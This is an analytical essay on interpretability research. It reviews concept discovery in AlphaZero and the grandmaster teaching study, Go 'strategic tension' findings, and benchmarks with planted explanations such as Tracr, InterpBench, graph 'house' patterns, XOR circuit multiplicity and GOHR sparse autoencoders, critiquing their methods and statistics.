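*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that probes can find human concepts in the program's network, but probes need labels, which people can't supply for concepts they don't have. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. To choose positions, they generated 1,308 AlphaZero games from a wide range of openings and compared two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart. They kept 3,974 positions where the two versions preferred different moves and the stronger version evaluated the results of those moves differently. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), includes the study and describes this selection process.

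For each position they ran the tree search and compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse ones. At every position along a line, a layer of the network produces a list of activations $z$. A concept direction $v$ gives each activation a weight, and the weighted sum $v\cdot z$ is the concept's score at that position. The method looks for the direction that solves

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every depth } t$$

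where $z_t^{+}$ comes from the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ from the worse one. The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the total size of the weights, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. (As written, setting every weight to zero would be a solution, so a working version has to require some minimum gap.) The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Many directions can satisfy these conditions. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are 3 and 1 in the good line and 1 and 2 in the bad one. A direction that counts only the first activation scores the lines 3 and 1, and a direction that takes the negative of the second scores them −1 and −2. Both score the good line higher, but they may represent different concepts. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each, which leaves far more directions to choose from. They narrowed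 the choice by adding comparisons with worse lines that branch off later, according to the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They hoped this would also make a direction less likely to mix several concepts.

The researchers tested the method on familiar concepts, using positions with known labels. On new positions, the directions for individual pieces satisfied the conditions at least 95 per cent of the time, but those for the parts of Stockfish's evaluation did so only 73 to 77 per cent of the time.

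### Which concepts are rare in human games?

To select concepts that might be new to people, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and another 17,184 from human games. They calculated a set of basic directions, $u_i$, from the activations for each group of positions. They then tried to rebuild every concept direction from $k$ of AlphaZero's basic directions, and from the same number of human ones. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

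$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2$$

A positive score means that AlphaZero's games provide the better building blocks. A concept passed if its score was positive for every $k$ tested, and this filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts.

The score measures whether a pattern of activations is unusual in human games, so a plan that grandmasters already understand may count as new because it rarely comes up. Schut acknowledges that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a complex new idea will usually resemble familiar ones. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, since the concept directions came from its games. Researchers could check this by extracting well-known concepts from the same games and counting how many the filter accepts as new.

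### A weaker network as the first pupil

Schut and colleagues also wanted concepts that another player could learn, and they tested this on a network before involving people. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scores at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every depth. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero from partway through its training, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the test prototypes. This selection step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

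They then trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities, making 50 passes through some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. They also trained a control student to match the same network's probabilities on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes improved faster, and reached a level that took AlphaZero tens of thousands of steps of self-play training.

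The prototype students also improved more than the control students on random positions, so prototypes may simply be better training material, whatever concept they share. A better control would be to train students on the prototypes of a different concept. Schut reports a similar test for two concepts. For each, she identified five linked and five unlinked concepts, using a statistical analysis of which concepts occur in the same positions. Students trained on one concept improved more on the linked concepts than on the unlinked ones, even after she allowed for the improvement from random training. So the lessons probably had some specific content, at least in those two cases.

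### Four grandmasters

The four human pupils were all current or former world champions. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw AlphaZero's move and its calculated lines for those puzzles. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

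Schut and colleagues report the results as percentages, from which the number of solved puzzles follows:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 puzzle |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. It is less clear whether the concepts caused the improvement.

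### What eleven more puzzles can show

Luck alone could explain the whole gain, but that is unlikely. If the lessons had changed nothing, dividing the same solved and unsolved puzzles at random between the two phases would produce a gain of 11 or more about one time in 50. But nearly half of the gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three gained six puzzles in total, which would happen by chance about one time in eight.

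The standard error in the thesis looks too small. Schut reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Since each change is a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32 for any set of changes with that average and those counts. The average gain is still probably above zero, but its size is much less certain than Schut suggests.

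Practice is a bigger problem than luck. After seeing a dozen solutions, a strong player will have noticed that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles, and may start looking for stranger moves. That would raise the player's score even if they hadn't learned the concept being taught. Schut acknowledges this possibility, and that the study didn't test players on an untaught concept for comparison. She doubts the effect was large, because top players already work extensively with chess programs, and adds that learning to look for the patterns a program would consider would be useful anyway.

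Her second point is fair about chess, but in making it she gives up the claim that the players learned the concepts. Players also can't learn from experience with chess programs how the puzzles in this study were chosen. One of these very experienced players matched none of AlphaZero's first 12 moves.

The study could have included a control without more grandmasters by having each player study half of the concepts and then take a test on all of them. General practice should help about equally with both halves, so a larger gain on the studied half would be evidence that the players had learned specific concepts. This design would have taken more of the players' time, which was already short. Michie's strictest standard also requires a similar comparison, because the pupil's improvement alone isn't enough to meet it.

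The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the third phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut suggests they fell back on familiar strategies. She calls the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

### A bishop move with more than one explanation

In one of the first-phase puzzles, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black is likely to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's pawn has moved from h7 to h6.

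After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and gave two reasons. The pawn on h6 makes Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 less attractive, and it gives White a target for a pawn advance on that side of the board.

Schut is more interested in a later queen sacrifice than in provoking a pawn weakness with a bishop, which is an old idea. In one of the critical lines, White trades the queen for a knight and a bishop and simply continues to develop. This works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. With the pawn still on h7, White would be losing. The grandmaster's published comment doesn't mention the sacrifice, and AlphaZero's main line doesn't contain it.

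Both accounts can be correct about the game without establishing what the concept direction responds to, because the player and the researchers based their reasons on lines of play, not on the network's activations.

Other puzzles for the same concept make it harder to name. In one, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that keeps a black knight out of e4 and prepares to advance a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut describes the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses, which would describe a lot of good chess. She also admits that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. Even so, the players' score on this concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four new ones. In one of these two, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forces a black rook onto a passive square, and in the other, a bishop move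 that stops White from advancing a pawn.

The statistical analysis links this concept most strongly to "space" and "recapture", two familiar chess ideas. But it found links between 29 per cent of all pairs of concepts, so a link by itself is not very informative.

### Learning from a teacher who cannot speak

The grandmasters saw good moves and the lines that would follow, but received no explanation in words. Go players get the same from a program such as KataGo. Players have to work out the reasons themselves, perhaps by forming a plan first and then checking whether the program's replies refute it.

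Go professionals seem to have learned a lot this way. Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals made better decisions and played novel moves more often after AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* cites similar findings from other research on board games, but also evidence that players have converged on fewer patterns.

The same study measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other. It repeatedly adds a stone at a random empty point and records the change in KataGo's estimate of who will own each group and contested area. Two parts get a strong link if their ownership consistently shifts together, whether towards the same player or towards opposite ones. The link also depends on their distance and on details such as the groups' liberties. The study defines "strategic tension" as the largest eigenvalue of the table of links,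 which is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked at once, so that one move can affect several of them.

In professional games, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling at a higher level than before. Today's professionals are closer to the Go programs in this respect than earlier professionals were. They don't seem to have simply copied where programs play, because habits such as how far apart they place consecutive moves have not shifted towards those of the programs with the highest tension.

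The title claims more than these results support. The rise began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The study points out that this coincides with early programs based on tree search, such as Crazy Stone, but players could learn much less from those programs. There is also no comparison group of modern professionals who trained without programs. Higher tension doesn't mean better play, since novices' games have more tension than masters' games, and random moves produce even more.

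Even with these doubts, the Go results matter for the chess study, because if professionals can learn from a program's moves alone, grandmasters might improve after seeing AlphaZero's moves even if no one had found a real concept in its network. The concept directions only determined which moves the grandmasters saw. To measure what the directions contributed, researchers could teach one group with prototypes and another with AlphaZero moves that are equally surprising and difficult but chosen without the directions.

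### Useful lessons that describe the network wrongly

Even in a perfect experiment of this kind, improvement alone couldn't show that a lesson accurately describes the network, because a good chess book improves its readers' play without describing any neural network.

Suppose that the direction in the bishop example responds to how few safe squares Black's knights have. High-scoring positions might also tend to let White provoke a pawn weakness. A grandmaster who studies them might then conclude that it helps to provoke weaknesses before retreating, and find more of AlphaZero's moves. The lesson would be true of chess and useful to the player, but it would misdescribe what the network computes.

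A faithful explanation can also fail as a lesson. Du's account of how the edge of the board affects Leela Zero's probability of passing made a correct prediction about the network, but no Go player would play better for knowing it. If we judged explanations by how well they teach players, we would reject that account and accept the mistaken one about provoking weaknesses.

Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves, which brings their test a little closer to faithfulness because a player who learned to predict AlphaZero's mistakes would get credit for them. But AlphaZero is so strong that learning better chess and learning to predict AlphaZero mostly lead to the same answers. Positions where AlphaZero chooses a bad move would separate the two, if the researchers could find enough of them.

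A defender of the method can reply that researchers can test the direction itself by changing the activations. Schut and colleagues did this for concepts with human labels. They replaced the activations $z$ of a layer with

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far the activations move towards the concept direction and $\beta$ adjusts the scale. They used a collection of strategic puzzles with 100 positions for each theme. Strengthening a theme's direction could raise the share of its puzzles that AlphaZero's policy output solved. Directions that had done better on labelled test positions produced larger improvements. This is evidence that directions found in this way can affect the network's choice of move and are not merely correlated with it.

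That experiment tested familiar themes, such as using a vacated square, rather than the concepts the grandmasters studied. Repeating it with a taught concept would supply much of the missing evidence. If the explanation is correct, weakening the concept direction in the bishop position should make the move to g5 less likely and the natural move to e3 more likely. Weakening a random direction of the same size should have less effect, as should weakening the concept direction in unrelated positions.

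If that worked, it would connect the direction to AlphaZero's move, but not yet to the grandmaster's reason for the move. To test that reason, researchers would have to change the board. They could start with Black's pawn already on h6, so that the bishop has nothing to provoke. If the direction represents provoking that weakness, the line with the bishop on g5 should lose its advantage in the concept's score. Researchers could also ask the grandmasters to predict which new positions will score highly on the concept they studied. A grandmaster who could do this would have learned something about the network as well as about chess.

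## Networks whose explanation is known in advance

Nobody designed the concepts in AlphaZero's network, so there was no known design to compare the grandmasters' reasons with. Some researchers instead choose the explanation first, build a network that follows it, and check whether an explanation method can recover it.

### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that Leela Chess Zero uses. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x".

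Tracr lists the program's steps and the values each step can take, then translates each step into a small piece of network. It stacks the pieces in a workable order and writes out the weights. In the finished network, one layer marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to and including the current position. For "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

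The attention head in this network gives each of $n$ letters a weight of $1/n$ before adding them up, so no activation holds the number of x's. An explanation in which the network counts the x's and then divides by the number of letters is therefore wrong. It gives the right output for every string, so comparing outputs could not reveal the mistake, but comparing the explanation with the known program does. Another compiled network sorts numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one, so an explanation that mentions merging two halves would be wrong.

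Lindner and colleagues offered Tracr as a way to test explanation methods and left most of the testing to others. Compiled networks also have an unusually tidy structure, in which most weights are zero and each variable has its own activations. A method could do well on them and still fail on a trained network, where many computations share the same activations.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

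In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks that look more like ordinary trained ones but still have a known explanation, so they trained 86 small transformers to follow chosen circuits. A circuit is a set of a network's parts and connections that together do a particular job. Most of the circuits came from Tracr programs.

The training assigns each step of the circuit to a part of the network and then uses activation patching to enforce the assignment. Let $N_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the network's output on input $b$ when part $V$ has the activations it would have on another input, $s$. Let $C_{U\leftarrow s}(b)$ be the circuit's output after the same swap in step $U$. Training pushes the network towards

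$$N_{V\leftarrow s}(b) = C_{U\leftarrow s}(b) \quad\text{and}\quad N_{W\leftarrow s}(b) = y_b$$

where $V$ is the part assigned to step $U$, $W$ is any part without an assigned step, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$.

Suppose the circuit computes $3x+2$ by first working out $3x$. On the input 1, it returns 5. If we patch the intermediate value, replacing it with 12, its value for the input 4, the circuit returns 14. The network should also return 14 when we patch the part assigned to that step, and still return 5 when we patch any unassigned part. An earlier training method enforced only the first condition, and Gupta and colleagues found that parts outside the circuit still affected the output of networks trained with it. They trained their 16 main networks until both conditions held in every test on held-out inputs.

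They used these 16 networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. Each method ranked the network's connections, and a good ranking put the planted connections above the rest.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | patches connections and keeps those that matter | – |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | estimates the effect of patching from gradients at several points | no significant difference |
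| Subnetwork probing, by connection | learns which connections to switch off | significantly worse |
| Subnetwork probing, by part | learns which whole parts to switch off | significantly worse |
| Edge attribution patching | estimates the effect of patching from gradients | significantly worse |

There was strong evidence that ACDC scored better than subnetwork probing by part, with a p-value of about 0.0004. A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score of the other method about 74 per cent of the time. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown little difference between the two methods. On one network, however, three of the other four methods beat ACDC.

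Gupta and colleagues conclude that the integrated-gradients method is as good as ACDC because the two did not differ significantly. By that reasoning, subnetwork probing by connection would also be as good as ACDC, since it did not differ significantly from the integrated-gradients method, but it was significantly worse than ACDC. Sixteen networks are probably too few to rank the top methods.

The way the researchers planted the circuits may also have influenced the ranking. The trained networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every patching test, and this could disadvantage gradient-based methods. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst case, because a method that fails on such simple networks should not succeed on large ones. But a method that failed because of unusually small gradients might still succeed on large networks that don't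 have them.

The planted circuits are an imperfect answer key, too. Replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with their averages did not change the output, as expected, but setting them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

### Patterns planted in the data

Many benchmarks plant a pattern in the training data that determines the correct labels, instead of building a known explanation into the network. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned against treating such a pattern as the ground truth for a network's explanation, because the network may have found another way to predict the labels.

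In a common test, researchers plant "houses", each a square with a triangle on top, in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. The network has to recognise the points that belong to a house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone predicts the answer nearly as well as the whole house.

Suppose a network recognises the point at the top of the roof only by its triangle. A faithful explanation marks the triangle's three points. The answer key contains all five points of the house, so the explanation contains three of the key's five points and scores 0.6. Another method marks all five points and scores 1, although the bottom two have no effect on the output. The test therefore gives the worse explanation a higher score. Deleting the bottom two points would reveal the problem, because the output would stay the same.

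The paper proposes using as the key the smallest pattern that predicts the answer. This would help here, but a different network might use the whole house, so researchers still have to check each network by changing the graph. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a network may predict poorly and base its predictions on something else entirely, and that in some existing benchmarks, randomly chosen points or links can recover the supposed ground truth.

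The warning also applies to newer benchmarks. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) tests explanation methods on real molecules by comparing their explanations with the known reason for each label, and it reports limitations in existing methods. A low score counts against a method only if the network uses that same reason. In Go, the rules determine which groups live, just as a planted pattern determines the label, but KataGo's network judged circular groups in some other way.

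### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

If researchers can't rely on a planted answer, they can test explanations against the network directly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They chose a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

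Researchers often look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit, running each without the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in a circuit, they then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 complete interpretations.

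Researchers can also write down an algorithm first and search for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues did this with two algorithms for XOR. They matched each algorithm's steps to neurons, and a match passed if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as patching those neurons. Each algorithm passed in several places in the network.

| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed |
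|---|---|---|
| Circuits | computes XOR with the rest removed | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits | every gate fits the activations | 45,543 |
| Placements of two algorithms | patching always has the predicted effect | 159 |

They repeated the search on many networks with between two and five neurons per layer. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and under 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The true numbers of circuit readings may be higher, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

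### How the readings differ

These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit, and many of them are nearly the same.

Both neurons in the circuit's first layer are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so a reading has to divide these three levels into two. The neuron means "neither" or "not both", depending on where the reading divides them. Half of the 24 readings swap these meanings between the two neurons. If explanations could use three values, one could describe both neurons as tracking how many inputs are 1, without choosing where to divide the levels.

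Some readings of a network differ only in cases that never arise. For example, a second-layer neuron can be read as turning on when "not both" or "neither" is true, or as copying "not both". These readings would disagree only if "neither" were true and "not both" false, which is impossible.

Other readings differ about how the network works. In both of the following readings, one second-layer neuron represents XOR and the other represents its opposite. In the first reading, the output copies the XOR neuron, and in the second, it reverses the other neuron. The two neurons always have opposite values when the network runs normally, so the activations fit both readings. Patching one neuron at a time would distinguish between the readings, and might show that neither is right because the output depends on both neurons.

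The tests also rejected 52 of the 56 formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues tried on this network. Two of the four that passed, "at least one, but not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's two states is labeled 1.

### What "the correct explanation" can mean

The results show that an explanation is correct relative to certain tests and a certain vocabulary, and that several explanations may qualify. This is true even when the explanation was planted in the network. Gupta and colleagues train the network so that parts outside the planted circuit don't affect the output, which makes it hard for a circuit that uses those parts to pass the tests. But the parts assigned to the planted circuit are whole attention heads or layers, and there may be more than one correct account of what happens inside them.

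Méloux and colleagues found that adding a preference for simpler circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Zhou and colleagues faced the same problem when they had two different exact accounts of one KataGo score, and their method picked the one with less total weight. Stricter causal tests seem more promising. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

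Another response is to accept several explanations. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Descriptions at different levels need not conflict either. For example, a neuron can track how many inputs are 1 and also have a high value when neither is. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and at the same level. The output can't depend only on the first neuron and also depend only on the second.

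A more practical response is to judge explanations by their use. If two explanations make the same predictions about everything a user wants to do with the network, it hardly matters which one the user picks. Either explanation of the XOR network is enough for someone who only wants to predict its output, but someone who wants to change the output by editing one neuron needs to know which neuron the output depends on.

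### A game with hidden rules

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small network that plays the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the player has to work out a rule by trial and error. Each board has nine objects, and the player puts them one by one into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each attempt according to one of two rules:

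| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The network never receives the name of the rule. In the published examples, it starts by following rule 2. If the game rejects the first attempt, the network switches to rule 1 and clears the board. A perfect player would also get the first attempt wrong half the time, averaging half an error per nine-object board.

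Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked for features that matched the chosen shape or bucket. Features with at least 80 per cent precision covered an average of 78.5 per cent of the decisions with a given shape and all decisions with a given bucket.

The result for buckets is less impressive than it sounds, because a decision counts as covered if any of the selected features is active. As a group, these features had a precision of only 51.3 per cent. A group can be less precise than its individual features. If five features are each right 80 times and wrong 20 times, and they are right about the same decisions but wrong about different ones, the group is right 80 times out of 180. The researchers also trained the features to help predict the network's move, so it's unsurprising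 that some of them indicate the chosen bucket.

One of the more interesting features is active at the start of episodes when the network puts a circle in bucket 1, an attempt that succeeds about half the time. This fits the description of the network as trying out rule 2. But Tan and colleagues do not report changing any feature to see whether the network's moves change.

The known rules show which moves are correct, but not how the network chooses them. The network might infer which rule is in force, or it might follow rule 2 unless it sees a rejection. Both methods produce the moves in the published examples. To tell the methods apart, researchers could give the network a history in which the game rejected a circle in bucket 0. That rejection means rule 2 is in force, so a network that infers the rule should follow rule 2, while one that only reacts to rejections should switch to rule 1.

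Ordinary episodes may already test whether the network needs the rejection in its input or learns from accepted moves. The input includes at most eight earlier attempts. Under rule 1, a wrong first guess and nine accepted moves make ten attempts, so the input no longer includes the rejection by the last one. A network that needs the rejection would return to rule 2 and misplace the final object, while one that learns from accepted moves would place it correctly. Tan and colleagues describe the play qualitatively and give no error rates for each attempt.

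### From planted networks to Go

Exhaustive search is impossible in a Go network such as Leela Zero, because the number of subsets of its 10,240 channels has more than 3,000 digits. The XOR networks had more valid explanations as they grew, which suggests that a Go network would have a huge number. But Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network of fixed size had to learn more tasks, up to about four. A Go network has to judge ladders, eyes and races for liberties with the same activations, so we can't infer how many explanations it has from its size alone.

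Go also provides far more inputs for telling rival explanations apart than XOR, which has only four. Two explanations of a Go network may agree on ordinary positions and disagree on rare ones, as happened with KataGo's circular groups.

A bigger difference is that every planted network follows a short program, because its builders chose one. Success on such networks doesn't show how a method would perform on a network that follows no short program. The routes that Du traced into Leela Zero's channel 118 recovered less than a third of the ladder breaker's effect. A method that always returns a small circuit could describe that fraction well and leave out the rest.

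Researchers could test for this by training a network to follow hundreds of overlapping local rules, like those other researchers described in Othello-GPT, and checking whether an explanation method identifies those rules or produces a general rule that the network doesn't follow.

Part of the explanation for KataGo's play is known in advance, because hand-written code detects ladders and passes the results to the network as input. Researchers could change this input while leaving the stones alone, measure how the move probabilities change, and check whether an explanation method predicts the change. If the method credits a distant stone with an effect that comes from the ladder input, its explanation of the network is wrong, even if that stone does determine whether the ladder works.
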